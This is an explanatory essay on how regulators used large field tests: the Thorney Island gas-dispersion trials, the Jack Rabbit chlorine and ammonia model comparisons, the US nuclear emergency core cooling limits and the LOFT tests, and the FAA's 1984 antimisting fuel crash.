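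In January 1984 a minister told Parliament that the Thorney Island trials had cost over £1.7 million and that a large group of British and international sponsors had jointly supported them (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1984). HSE's research and laboratory division was spending £14.8 million that year, about a quarter of it on research projects. If HSE had paid for the trials on its own, they would have taken nearly half of a year's project money.

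HSE and its 38 partners paid an average of about £44,000 each. The European Commission paid the most, from a programme on nuclear power plant safety. It was worried that a cloud of flammable gas from a nearby store or a passing ship could drift to a reactor and explode.

Joint funding is risky because a company that stores chlorine benefits if tests show that the gas does not travel far. HSE limited this risk, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing the type of release and trying it 42 times with its own money before it looked for partners. Many sponsors later obtained the complete records on magnetic tape, so none of them could secretly have left out an unfavourable reading. Each sponsor could also add its own instruments during a trial, but only HSE did, using a ring of cameras 700 m across.

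Sponsors can influence the choice of questions more easily than the readings. An operator would probably welcome trials with fences and trees because they were likely to show lower gas concentrations further away, and they did. A regulator needs the same information, so running these trials is not evidence of bias.

People outside the consortium had more reason to complain, because at first only the sponsors could use the data. A resident of Canvey Island who doubted HSE's advice could not have had the trials checked independently. HSE and its partners made the data public around 1985. Anyone can now get records of 43 gas releases from ADMLC's *Thorney Island*, a web page run by a British committee on dispersion modelling. These apparently include some releases that other bodies commissioned at the site.

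Joint funding seems to have helped the trials gain acceptance among specialists. The US Department of Transportation paid for a separate series at Thorney Island, and the American Gas Research Institute organised a study of computer models that used a release there as Britain's contribution. But both organisations wanted data, so their interest is weak evidence about whether the public trusted the results.

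HSE also waited to seek a consensus until it had dealt with likely causes of dispute. One was how long a period to average a sensor's signal over. A heavy cloud arrives with a sharp peak, and averaging over a longer period lowers that peak substantially, so two teams could get different "measured" values from the same record and each claim that its model fitted. HSE's staff worked out the size of this effect, while university researchers studied the variation between releases.

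### A workbook for non-specialists

In 1984 Britain introduced the CIMAH rules, which required operators of major hazard sites to assess possible accidents and, in some cases, to report to HSE. Rex Britter of Cambridge and Jim McQuaid of HSE wrote their 1988 workbook for the people who had to do this, few of whom understood heavy gas.

A user of the method calculates a form of the Richardson number from the amount of gas released, the gas's density and the wind speed, then reads from a chart how far the gas must travel to thin out to a given concentration. The charts combine results from Thorney Island with other field trials and laboratory work. The method addresses buildings, slopes and heat from the ground afterwards, through corrections or warnings.

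The workbook described prediction within a factor of two as a realistic goal and said there was now a sound consensus on many aspects of the subject. McQuaid had helped run the programme that was meant to produce this consensus, so his word alone was weak evidence for it, but the workbook gave critics something definite to test.

The Thorney Island trials also served as a check on computer models. Developers had been comparing their models with experiments in so many different ways that nobody could easily say which model was better, and some had not tested theirs against all the relevant data. Thorney Island gave them a common reference for decades. HSE now uses DRIFT, a model that began at the Atomic Energy Authority before the consultancy ESR Technology took it over. ESR Technology's *DRIFT 3 and 2 Comparisons with Data 2012* (2012) still included Thorney Island among the trials used to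 compare a new version with the old one.

The programme changed the calculations behind many separate decisions, such as whether a council should allow new houses near a chlorine tank. It did not produce a single number that HSE could write into a rule, so its effect is harder to see than a changed limit would be, and probably harder for an opponent to challenge.

### Chlorine in the Utah desert

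The Thorney Island trials used a harmless substitute at air temperature, but chlorine usually escapes from a pressurised tank as a cold mixture of vapour and droplets. The United States had several such accidents, including those at Festus, Macdona and Graniteville, none of which killed ten or more people. *Jack Rabbit II Inter-model Comparison Exercise* (Chang, Hanna and Mazzola, 2019) compares those death tolls with model predictions in explaining why new trials were necessary.

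The US Army released chlorine nine times at its Dugway Proving Ground in 2015 and 2016, in a series of trials called Jack Rabbit II. The releases ranged from 5 to 20 tons, so the largest was close to the load of a road tanker. According to *DRIFT dispersion model predictions for the Jack Rabbit II model inter-comparison exercise* (Tucker, Gant and colleagues, 2021), the trials were meant partly to give emergency responders practical knowledge.

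Scientists in seven countries then ran 17 widely used models on three of the trials. Every team received the same emission and weather figures and submitted its predictions in a fixed format (Mazzola, Hanna and colleagues, 2021, *Results of comparisons of the predictions of 17 dense gas dispersion models*). This dealt with the old complaint that teams could choose their own trials, inputs and measure of success when validating a model.

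The models generally predicted the highest concentration at each distance, from 0.2 to 11 km, to within a factor of two. The typical prediction was within about 10 per cent of the cloud's measured height but about 50 per cent greater than its measured width. Five or six models did consistently better than the rest.

At any given distance, however, the highest and lowest predictions differed by a factor of about 30. If concentration falls with the square of distance, an error of a factor of two moves the edge of the danger zone by about 40 per cent, which a planner can cover with a safety margin. An error of a factor of 30 moves it more than fivefold. The models' good results as a group are therefore little help to a regulator who relies on one of the outliers.

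HSE took part and examined its own model, DRIFT. *Jack Rabbit II Chlorine Release Experiments* (2022) concluded that DRIFT gives reliable predictions for large chlorine releases and that these results, together with earlier evaluations, make it suitable to inform HSE's decisions. HSE had an interest in this conclusion because it had based advice on DRIFT for years, but the shared inputs and the 16 rival models make it more convincing than a private check would be. The trials took place in a flat desert, where the sand absorbs hardly any chlorine. Mazzola and colleagues expect plants and richer soil to remove a significant amount, so the Utah results do not directly show how well DRIFT would perform in the English countryside.

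### Ammonia: the comparison came first

Jack Rabbit III is to do the same for ammonia. Ammonia is lighter than air as a warm gas, but it can form a cold, heavy cloud when it escapes from a pressurised tank. A burst ammonia tank at Potchefstroom in South Africa killed 18 people in the 1970s. Interest in ammonia as a fuel for ships is growing.

The organisers compared the models before the large trials, reversing the usual order. They used six older releases, three from the 1983 Desert Tortoise series in Nevada, which HSE had supported, and three much smaller ones from the FLADIS series in Sweden in the 1990s. *Pressure-Liquefied Ammonia Jet Dispersion* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2025) covers 27 sets of results from 21 teams. With suitable inputs, most models met the usual acceptance standards, although the predictions at any distance could differ by a factor of 10 to 100. Part of the disagreement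 came from the users, since teams that used the same model mostly got different answers.

No type of model was clearly best. Several chart-based methods matched the data as closely as elaborate computer simulations did. The methods tested included the 1988 workbook, according to ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*.

The exercise was structured but could not be blind, because the measurements had been in print for decades and a team might already have adjusted its model to fit them. New trials would allow a stricter, blind test if the organisers collect the modellers' predictions before releasing the measurements.

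HSE's own contribution shows how much uncertainty may remain even with a good model. Hetherington, Tickle and colleagues (2022), in *DRIFT Modelling of the Desert Tortoise and FLADIS Ammonia Trials*, found that more than half of DRIFT's predictions were within a factor of two of the measurements. They then ran the model 150 times for one Desert Tortoise trial, varying four uncertain inputs. At 800 m the results ranged from about a third to three times the standard prediction, mainly because of wind speed and air stability. At 100 m every run overestimated the concentration, by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.5, which errs on the side of caution. The team wants to use such calculations to decide where to put the sensors in the new trials.

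Those trials are late. In *Jack Rabbit III Update* (2021), a presentation, the US Department of Homeland Security set out a staged plan of laboratory experiments, a wind-tunnel study and small outdoor releases, and invited partners to join. Utah Valley University, which helps to involve emergency services, expected field trials in 2024, probably in more than one climate. Gant and colleagues were still calling them future experiments in 2025, and ADMLC still lists the large releases as planned. For large ammonia jets, modellers continue to depend heavily on the four releases in the Nevada desert in 1983.

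## Reactor emergency cooling: limits set years before the large test

The Thorney Island tests came before the workbook for companies on how to predict a gas cloud. For the emergency cooling of nuclear reactors, the United States set limits before running a large test. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over its regulatory work in 1975, issued an interim limit in 1971 and a permanent rule in 1973. The first large test with a nuclear core came at the end of 1978.

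### A broken pipe

A large power reactor contains about 100 tons of uranium, in ceramic pellets stacked inside tens of thousands of thin rods. Each rod's outer tube, called the cladding, is made of a zirconium alloy. At full power the centre of a pellet reaches about 4,000°F, while flowing water keeps the cladding near 600°F. These figures come from *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account of the dispute that sides with the AEC's critics.

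If a main pipe breaks, the high-pressure water turns largely to steam and rushes out, a stage engineers call the blowdown. The chain reaction stops, because it needs water to slow the neutrons, but the radioactive material already in the rods gives off enough heat to melt them. The emergency core cooling system, a set of tanks, pumps and pipes, therefore has to refill the vessel within about a minute. If the system failed, the core would begin to melt within minutes. It could melt through the steel vessel within an hour and through the concrete floor within about a day.

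For years the AEC relied on the containment, the strong building around the reactor, to hold in whatever a melted core released. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, writes that the AEC stopped assuming this would work in 1966, and that public safety then depended on keeping the core from melting. Designers had based the emergency cooling systems almost entirely on simplified computer calculations. Walker was the NRC's historian, though he says the agency left his conclusions to him.

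### Why the large test slipped

The AEC was already planning a large experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), at its reactor testing station in Idaho. LOFT was a small but complete reactor in which researchers would deliberately let the cooling water escape. They first planned to let the accident run its course, but in 1967 the AEC redirected the project to test emergency cooling. Emergency cooling was the right thing to test by then, but the redesign nearly stopped construction for two years.

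The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, caused further delay. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, complained in 1968 that Phillips had failed to recruit the engineers it needed, and another company soon took over most of the work. Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards, so that a faulty part would not spoil an experiment. Phillips objected that a reactor meant to have an accident did not need the standards of a commercial plant. Many of those standards did not exist yet. By Shaw's count, a nuclear plant had to meet as many as 5,000 standards, but professional bodies had written only about 100 specifically for reactors.

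The AEC was also short of money for safety research. Between 1968 and 1971 it spent about $23 million a year on such research for ordinary water-cooled reactors, down from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s. The Vietnam war and new social programmes had squeezed the federal budget, and Shaw gave a growing share of the safety money to the breeder, a future type of reactor that would make more fuel than it used. The government's budget office asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing reactors that it had judged to be safe. Any agency that sets limits before it tests can expect the same question, because each licence it grants makes the test look less necessary.

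The manufacturers refused to pay more. They considered their designs safe enough, and doubted that LOFT's results would apply to much larger plants or arrive in time to be useful. Some members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, also doubted that the results would apply to much larger plants. By early 1970 Shaw's division expected the first nuclear tests in late 1974, but they did not take place until late 1978.

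### Nine inches of core

Before LOFT was ready, its supporting programme ran small "semiscale" experiments. In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four of them with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the core electrically, let the water escape through a simulated break and then injected emergency coolant. High steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

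The rig had a single loop of pipework, whereas a commercial plant has two to four, which give the water other ways to reach the core. Researchers could therefore infer little from the result about how a real plant would behave. But it damaged confidence in the computer programs, which had predicted a different result. The case for every plant's emergency cooling relied on those programs. One of the scientists involved said they were fairly sure they could flood a core but could not quantify the margin of safety.

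The AEC's head of regulation, Harold Price, set up a task force under the nuclear engineer Stephen Hanauer. Hanauer soon learned that the Idaho team had taken the rig apart to build a better one and there was no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT there were about to lose their jobs.

He also heard about results from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where scientists were heating fuel rods until they failed. Industry experiments had suggested that the rods' cladding would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but the Oak Ridge results suggested it might swell by more than 100 per cent, which could obstruct the flow of water between the rods. Manufacturers also claimed that cladding would survive at up to 2,700°F, but Oak Ridge found that it became significantly more brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

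The AEC tried to keep all this quiet and at first did not tell the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* reported the semiscale failures on its front page on 26 May 1971. By then the AEC had begun asking for the safety money that the budget office had cut. It got an extra $2 million, although one senior AEC manager thought it needed $30 or $40 million.

### The interim limit of June 1971

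Price had wanted the task force to report within a month. Its members disagreed about how far to trust the computer programs, and the commissioners decided not to wait for them. In June 1971 they issued interim criteria with immediate effect. In a calculated accident:

- the cladding must not get hotter than 2,300°F
- no more than 1 per cent of all the cladding may react with water or steam
- the core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the cladding must cool down before it becomes brittle enough to break
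- the system must go on removing heat for as long as the radioactive fuel produces it

Manufacturers also had to assume that emergency water injected during the blowdown would bypass the core, as it had in the semiscale tests. This meant they could not count on a quarter to a third of the supply. A few plants would have to reduce power, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at Turkey Point in Florida and 2 per cent at Indian Point II in New York.

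Judge Robinson (1975) reprinted the criteria in the ruling on *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth, Petitioners, v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In them, the AEC noted that further detailed experiments could be the basis for revising the temperature limit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972), recalled telling the commissioners that the criteria were "an interim solution only". The committee thought that some provisions were clearly cautious and others perhaps not cautious enough, but that the balance was adequate for interim use. It asked for more experiments and better designs. It also wanted the AEC to lift restrictions if design changes removed the need for them or someone showed they were unnecessary.

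In form, this was a good interim limit. It reflected the seriousness of the bad test result, reduced some plants' power and specified the kind of evidence that would change it. Walker nevertheless concludes that the AEC acted mainly for political reasons. More than 50 plant applications were under review, some regions were short of electricity, hearings in Congress were days away, and President Nixon had just announced an energy plan that relied on the breeder reactor. Walker argues that the AEC could have waited for more data if the technical problem had been its main concern. That is debatable, because waiting would have left eleven operating plants under assumptions that the AEC's own experiments had just called into question.

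His criticism of how the AEC set the limits is harder to answer. The agency had hidden the test results and then published criteria before its own experts had finished their review, so people who doubted the numbers also had good reason to distrust the agency.

### Eighteen months of hearings

The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called in July 1971 for a halt to new operating licences until the AEC had resolved the question. Using a 1957 AEC study, it estimated that a large release in unfavourable weather could kill people up to 75 miles downwind. In October it attacked the interim criteria, arguing that the 2,300°F limit was too high and that the computer programs were inadequate. The programs assumed that the rods would keep their shape, although researchers at Oak Ridge had seen rods swell, buckle and burst at temperatures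 hundreds of degrees below the limit.

Henry Kendall, a physicist in the group, calculated from the Oak Ridge data that about 85 per cent of the fuel rods might swell enough to block 70 to 100 per cent of a coolant channel. He visited the laboratory to ask whether he had used its data properly. One of its directors reported to Shaw that Kendall had used the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy. By then the AEC had stopped paying for the experiments.

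Environmental groups were raising the issue at one plant after another, so in November 1971 the AEC opened a single national proceeding to decide whether to keep the interim criteria. The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Much of the most damaging testimony came from the AEC's own people. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who had reviewed cooling systems for the agency's standards division, had warned before the criteria came out that the programs could not provide a clear basis for licensing. Colmar told the hearing that some reduction in power was desirable until better experiments were available.

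Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, explained that the result depended heavily on one variable in the programs. If its true value was 20 per cent lower, a system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses considered a difference of that size within the error of measurement. Hanauer thought the criteria were cautious enough, but admitted under questioning that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

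An Oak Ridge metallurgist, P. L. Rittenhouse, read out the names of 28 people in the AEC and its laboratories who he said shared his concerns. Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted very elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. He conceded that such experiments were expensive, but pointed out that the government had paid for full-scale tests of nuclear weapons. The manager of the safety programme in Idaho, J. Curtis Haire, testified that Shaw's division stopped his laboratory from openly discussing its views on safety. Shaw had accepted the word "censoring" the day before, but defended the practice as a way to keep speculation out of technical reports. Rosen lost his post in early January 1972, before he testified, and Haire lost his after testifying.

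*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* gives most of its space to the dissenters, which may exaggerate their number. Robinson found that the vast majority of witnesses considered the interim criteria adequate for the time being. Many of them worked for manufacturers or the AEC and so had an interest in saying this, while the dissenters in the laboratories were risking their funding. Counting witnesses is therefore a poor way to judge the engineering, as it was with GAO's panel on gas tankers.

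### Why 2,200 degrees and 17 per cent

By April 1973 the hearings had taken 122 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) proposed replacing the single limit of 2,300°F with two limits. The cladding should stay at or below 2,200°F (1,204°C), and oxidation should use up no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point. The commissioners adopted both limits in December.

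Both limits are meant to stop the rods from shattering. Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam, and oxygen makes the metal brittle. An oxide layer forms on the surface, with a layer of oxygen-rich metal beneath it. Only the metal further in stays ductile enough to carry a load. When emergency water reaches a hot rod, the sudden cooling can break its metal tube if it has become too brittle, and the pieces could obstruct the flow of water.

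At a steady temperature, the depth of the reaction grows with the square root of time. A tube exposed to steam on both sides therefore reaches 17 per cent in a quarter of the time it would take with steam on one side, because the reaction needs to go only half as deep on each side. When a rod bursts, steam gets inside, so the rule counts oxidation on the inner surface from the calculated moment of rupture.

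The 17 per cent figure came from experiments in which researchers heated pieces of cladding in steam or air and then quenched or crushed them. In a Westinghouse series, only samples with more than 17 per cent oxidation broke during quenching. In five older quench tests, two samples failed at about 19 and 30 per cent, but one survived at 20, so the boundary is not sharp.

The lower temperature limit rested on less evidence. Six samples that Oak Ridge had held at 2,400°F for only two minutes broke without bending, although more than 65 per cent of their thickness was still the inner metal that should have been ductile. According to the staff, hotter metal dissolves more oxygen, which makes it brittle even where the layer looks thick enough. The oxidation limit cannot prevent this because it restricts the total amount of oxygen, regardless of where the oxygen is. A cap on temperature avoids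 the problem by limiting how much oxygen the metal can dissolve.

The industry wanted looser limits, and its members disagreed with one another too.

| Party | Temperature limit (°F) | Oxidation limit |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 2,700 | equivalent to about 16% |
| Combustion Engineering | 2,500 | at least 65% of the inner metal left |
| Electric utilities | 2,500 | 12–17% |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 2,400 | 19% |
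| General Electric | 2,300 | none |
| AEC staff | 2,200 | 17% |

General Electric thought 2,700°F and 17 per cent were better limits, but did not ask for a change. Babcock & Wilcox argued that the Oak Ridge samples had been hotter than their reported temperatures. The staff saw some merit in this and suggested how to run better experiments, but kept the limit at 2,200°F until they were done. The staff admitted that 2,300°F would have been low enough to prevent melting and to limit the heat from the reaction with steam, but set the limit 100 degrees lower as a precaution against an effect that researchers had only just noticed.

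The interim limit changed in response to experiments, as the AEC had said it might. It became stricter, although the manufacturers had expected better data to work in their favour.

### A calculation meant to be wrong

Breaking a pipe in a working power plant to measure how hot the cladding got was not an option, so compliance with the 2,200°F limit depended on computer models and on who chose their assumptions. The AEC prescribed many of these assumptions in Appendix K, part of the same rule, and deliberately made several worse than reality.

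For example, owners had to consider a complete break of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends. They had to assume that the fuel gave off 20 per cent more heat after shutdown than the accepted standard. While water refilled the core, their models had to treat the main coolant pumps as seized, which makes it harder for steam to escape. The real pumps would probably be slowing down, but nobody had tested them under blowdown conditions. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff preferred an oxidation equation that it knew overstated the reaction at high temperatures.

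The staff called each such assumption a conservatism and acknowledged that nobody could find the total safety margin by adding up the separate margins, because the assumptions interact. Finding the total required comparing the cautious calculation with a realistic one whose errors were known. Several parties had tried realistic calculations, and all of them got significantly lower temperatures, but without estimates of uncertainty. The AEC therefore had good reason to believe that Appendix K erred on the safe side, but it could not say by how much.

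### "Reasonable assurance"

The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued during the hearings to stop twenty licensed plants from operating, rather than wait for a better rule. A federal district court ruled that they should have gone to the AEC first. They then asked the AEC to shut down the plants or derate them (restrict them to lower power).

The AEC's General Design Criterion 35 required a system that provides "abundant emergency core cooling". The petitioners argued that the interim criteria did not ensure that the systems would work. The AEC therefore could not assume that a plant meeting the interim criteria also met Criterion 35.

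The AEC refused, replying that the law required "reasonable assurance", which the interim criteria provided, and not a guarantee of risk-free operation. It also argued that a major loss-of-coolant accident was highly unlikely and that its plants had several overlapping layers of protection. It added that none of the experts the petitioners relied on supported such drastic relief. That may be true, but Colmar's testimony in favour of lower power came fairly close to supporting it.

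A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1975. Robinson, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the interim criteria supplied the details of Criterion 35, so a plant that met them also met Criterion 35. The petitioners had taken no part in the hearings on the interim criteria and could not now reopen them by other means. He added that if the AEC had to close plants whenever a witness at a hearing on stricter standards criticised the existing ones, it could never consider stricter standards without putting its past decisions in doubt.

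This reasoning is useful to any regulator that wants to review an interim limit in public, but it offers very little evidence about whether the pumps would have worked. The court considered only whether the AEC had acted arbitrarily and, with most experts on the agency's side, found that it had not.

### LOFT runs at last

LOFT's first large-break test with a nuclear core took place in December 1978, five years after the permanent rule. The core was about half as tall as a commercial one and produced roughly a sixtieth of the power. In test L2-3, in May 1979, the hottest cladding reached about 914 K (1,186°F), about 1,000°F below the limit.

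Most of the predictions for L2-3 were too high, by about 50 to 575 K. If the true peak was 914 K, the worst of them predicted a peak of 1,489 K, just over the regulatory limit of 1,477 K, when the test actually stayed 563 K below that limit.

The models had missed an effect called rewetting. Within seconds of the break, while the reactor was still losing pressure, water flowed back into the core and cooled the cladding before the emergency system had delivered any water.

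Researchers disagreed about whether owners of full-size plants could count on early rewetting. LOFT's main pumps had kept running, which helped push water towards the core. The temperature sensors on the outside of the rods may also have acted as small cooling fins. In the 1982 test L2-5, the operators cut off the pumps almost at once to suppress the early rewetting. The peak temperature rose to about 1,078 K, roughly 400 K below the limit. The favourable result therefore did not depend on rewetting alone, though the objection about LOFT's size remained.

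An international group of sponsors took over the American-funded LOFT programme from 1983 to 1989. That phase cost about $100 million, and the total, including construction and earlier tests, was much higher.

### The 1988 amendment

The NRC changed the rule in 1988. It explained in the Federal Register (1988) that research had confirmed many engineers' suspicion that cladding in a real accident would stay much cooler than Appendix K predicted. Plant owners could now use a realistic calculation instead, but they had to compare their model with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC accepted 95% as high enough.

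Suppose a realistic model predicts a peak of 1,400°F, and the owner estimates a 5 per cent chance that the true peak would exceed 1,750°F. The NRC compares 1,750°F with the limit of 2,200°F, so the plant passes on temperature. Under Appendix K, the same plant's calculated peak might have been close to 2,200°F, leaving no room to raise its power.

The limits themselves did not change. Only three comments addressed them, all in support. Appendix K also remained available indefinitely, because the NRC considered both methods safe and most commenters did not want to force owners to pay for new calculations they might not need.

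Fifteen years of research had also shown that a conservative rule can contain parts that are not conservative. Appendix K allowed a formula for heat transfer from the rods to steam and water that overestimated cooling under certain conditions. The NRC removed the formula from the approved list but let owners keep it in existing models as long as the overall result remained conservative enough, which was probably safe.

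Small and large tests changed different parts of the rule. Inexpensive laboratory work was enough to tighten the limits in 1973, because whether a short piece of tube is brittle does not depend on the size of the reactor. The NRC relaxed the calculation only after LOFT and many other experiments had provided data to check the models against, since the size of a vessel affects how steam and water move through it.

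One commenter objected that there was nothing wrong with large margins and that the NRC had no right to reduce them simply to save money. The NRC answered that large margins had served the public well in 1974, when uncertainty was great, but that money spent on needless margin could do more for safety elsewhere. The commenter also pointed out that full-scale tests of bypass, the effect that had caused alarm in 1970, were not yet complete. One had already shown more margin than small tests had led the NRC to expect, and the agency confidently predicted that the others could only reduce the uncertainty. So the NRC again changed its rule before the last large test, though this time with far more evidence.

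### What the excess caution cost

Appendix K had limited how much power some owners' plants could produce. The NRC estimated that a 5 per cent increase in power would save between $18 million and $127 million per plant in replacement energy, at present value over the plant's remaining life. The international phase of LOFT cost less than six such plants would save at the low estimate, or one plant at the high estimate.

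Not every plant stood to gain. Most General Electric plants could already get relief through a more realistic model that the NRC had approved under the old rule. Westinghouse, which had 47 plants running, told the NRC that accident calculations limited most of them, but it had a commercial interest in the change. Other equipment, such as turbines, also limited how far owners could raise power. The figures are also estimates of future savings, so they do not show what the caution had cost since 1974.

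The NRC considered the added risk negligible. A plant at 5 per cent higher power would hold up to 5 per cent more radioactive material, which was small compared with the uncertainty about how much would escape in a meltdown. There were possible safety benefits as well. With more freedom to arrange the fuel, operators could reduce the radiation that slowly weakens the steel vessel. The NRC also thought Appendix K's distorted picture of an accident might have led to less than ideal designs and operating procedures.

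### Fuel that stays in longer

The experiments behind the 1973 limits mostly used cladding that had never been inside a reactor. Since then, owners have kept fuel in use longer to get more energy from each ton (higher burnup). Cladding corrodes slowly in service and absorbs hydrogen. Later experiments at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois showed that cladding with a lot of hydrogen can become brittle well before it reaches 17 per cent oxidation. In 2014 the NRC proposed replacing the fixed oxidation limit with one that falls as the hydrogen content rises.

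Neither the 2,200°F limit nor the 17 per cent limit addresses the breakup of fuel inside the cladding. In a 2006 test at the Halden reactor in Norway, fuel with very high burnup crumbled into small fragments, and some of it escaped when the rod burst. Specialists have argued about how far the result applies to commercial plants, because the rod had a much higher burnup than the NRC allowed in the United States.

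## Aircraft fuel additive: a full-size crash that ended a planned rule

LOFT, the large reactor test, gave a milder result than the small experiments before it, but a large aviation test in 1984 gave a worse result than the smaller aviation tests had. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft, had spent years developing antimisting kerosene, a jet fuel with an additive to keep it from forming a flammable mist in a crash. On 1 December 1984, in a test called the Controlled Impact Demonstration, the FAA and the space agency NASA deliberately crashed a remotely piloted Boeing 720 loaded with this fuel, and the aircraft burned.

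The FAA had meant the programme to support a rule. Eleven months after the crash, Neal Blake, a senior FAA engineer, said the fuel had given too little protection for the agency to proceed with one. The FAA's *Proceedings of Fuel Safety Workshop* (1985) contains his speech and detailed papers by the engineers who ran the programme.

### Why the fuel resists misting

If a fuel tank breaks open while an aircraft is still moving, the rushing air tears the fuel into fine droplets. These ignite easily because they have a large surface for their volume, and the flame can spread back through the mist to the tank. Yaffee (1986), in *Antimisting Fuel Research and Development for Commercial Aircraft*, gives an estimate of 135 deaths a year worldwide from fires after otherwise survivable crashes.

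The FAA began looking for a safer fuel in 1964. Its first candidates were thick gels, which resisted fire but worked badly in engines and fuel systems. In the 1970s it turned to additives made of very long molecules, and chose FM-9 from the British company ICI. At a dose of just 0.3 per cent by weight, these molecules stretch and tangle when air pulls at the fuel, so the liquid breaks into coarse drops or sheets.

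The additive does not make kerosene fireproof. In laboratory tests, flames crossed a still pool of treated fuel about as fast as they crossed ordinary fuel. The additive also hinders the fine spray that engines need to burn fuel efficiently, so each engine needed a degrader, a pump that broke up the additive's long molecules just before the fuel entered the engine. After that, the fuel had lost most of its protection.

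### From spray rigs to catapults

Small laboratory rigs helped researchers reject poor additives, but their results did not agree well with one another or with larger tests. Researchers next spilled fuel from a wing section into a fast airstream. *Antimisting fuel spillage/air shear tests at Naval Weapons Center*, which covers work from 1975 to 1977, found that FM-9 could be effective and mapped the conditions under which it failed, at air speeds from 100 to 170 knots (185 to 315 km/h).

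The FAA had a similar rig. The agency released 85 US gallons (about 320 litres) of fuel through a hole in the front of a wing, usually at 20 gallons a second, and tried to light the spray with a propane torch. After more than 300 tests, it concluded that the additive prevented fireballs at up to 150 knots. At higher speeds the treated fuel could burn, but the flame spread slowly and did not travel back to the hole.

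Navy engineers then used a catapult to crash surplus military aircraft carrying the fuel, including an RB-66 in April 1983. The results agreed well with those from the wing rig. Other teams checked whether aircraft could fly on the fuel. A Convair 880 airliner made 14 flights with one of its four engines burning it, and the Boeing's engines and degraders ran on it for 11 hours before the final flight.

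By then the FAA was fairly confident. In 1980 a joint British and American committee had found the fuel feasible and thought that all the known problems could be solved technically. An FAA advisory committee believed the fuel could do more than any other single measure to reduce the danger of fire after a crash. Eugene Klueg, who managed the fuel programme, later wrote that the earlier tests had given "strong evidence" that the fuel would prevent a fireball. But the FAA had described the programme as high-risk from the start and, according to Yaffee, knew the fuel might not work.

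### Thirty-eight degrees off course

The Boeing was an obsolete four-engine airliner. Engineers anchored eight heavy steel cutters on a dry lakebed at Edwards Air Force Base in California to tear open its wings. They also set up several possible ignition sources, including electric landing lights and an open flame at the aircraft's tail. Technicians filled the tanks with about 11,400 gallons of treated fuel, and samples from every tank met the specification.

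A pilot on the ground had to hit a very small target with what Klueg called a marginal remote control system.

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at first contact | 150 knots | about 150 knots |
| Yaw (angle between the nose and the direction of travel) at first contact | under 2° | 13° |
| Roll at first contact | under 2° | 13° |
| Place of first contact | just before the cutters | about 410 feet (125 m) short |
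| Yaw at the cutters | little or none | 38° |
| Speed at the cutters | about 150 knots | 122 knots |
| Fuel release | 20–100 gallons a second from each hole | 300–400 gallons a second |

The left outer engine touched the ground first, and the aircraft swung further round as it slid. One cutter went into the side of the inner engine on the right wing and stopped it within one turn. The cutter then broke loose from the ground and cut into the wing from below. A second cutter hit the wing beside the engine, and the wing broke off. Most of the 2,150 gallons of fuel in the wing's inner tank poured out next to the wrecked engine. Fire broke out 0.14 seconds after the first cutter struck the engine, according to one FAA paper, or 1.2 seconds after, according to another.

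The cutter had released lubricating oil, hydraulic fluid and fuel that had already passed through the degrader, and these probably caught fire before the treated fuel did. An engine normally breaks away from the wing when it hits an obstacle, but this one took the blow from the side and stayed attached. The flame could persist in a sheltered pocket of swirling air behind the engine. Treated fuel poured into this pocket, where turbulence broke it up and heat vaporised it. The additive slows the formation of mist, but it cannot stop a hot fire from turning liquid fuel into vapour.

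Flames engulfed the fuselage for about eight seconds and then went out, leaving little more than soot on the paint. But the cutters had also sliced into the lower fuselage, and a cargo door had come open. Burning fuel got in through these openings, and the fire inside eventually destroyed the aircraft.

### Was it a fair trial?

The FAA's engineers had good grounds to say the crash was not a fair test of the fuel. The fuel escaped at least three times as fast as in their earlier tests, and most of the holes that let the fire in came from steel cutters, which a real runway would not have. Yaffee concluded that the fuel would "in all probability" have prevented the fire if the crash had gone as planned.

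The agency also reviewed more than 700 accidents from 1964 to 1983. It found no survivable accident that combined all the critical features of the test: a fire, a badly damaged engine still on the wing, a large fuel leak beside it, a yaw of more than 30° and ignition at 100 to 150 knots. It estimated that the fuel could have given protection in 36 of the 45 survivable fire accidents that it could classify.

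The claim that the crash was unique is weaker than it sounds, because almost any accident is unique if five details have to coincide, and a flame may be sheltered near a leak in other ways. The comparison with earlier accidents also depends on knowing where fuel escaped and what lit it. The FAA complained that investigators recorded too little about both, and it could not classify 19 of the 91 accidents with fires.

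There is also a strong case that the trial was fair enough. Real accidents do not follow a plan, and *Controlled Impact Demonstration Review* (1985) reports that the impact was still survivable. The aircraft reached the cutters at 122 knots, and the FAA had expected full protection up to 150 knots, so judged by speed alone, the fuel should have worked. The NASA paper *Full-Scale Transport controlled Impact Demonstration* calls the crash a setback for the fuel's developers and notes that it produced airflow patterns in which nobody had tested the fuel. That partly excuses the fuel's failure, but it is also a criticism of the earlier stages, which had tested a thorough range of speeds but hardly varied the shape of the wreckage.

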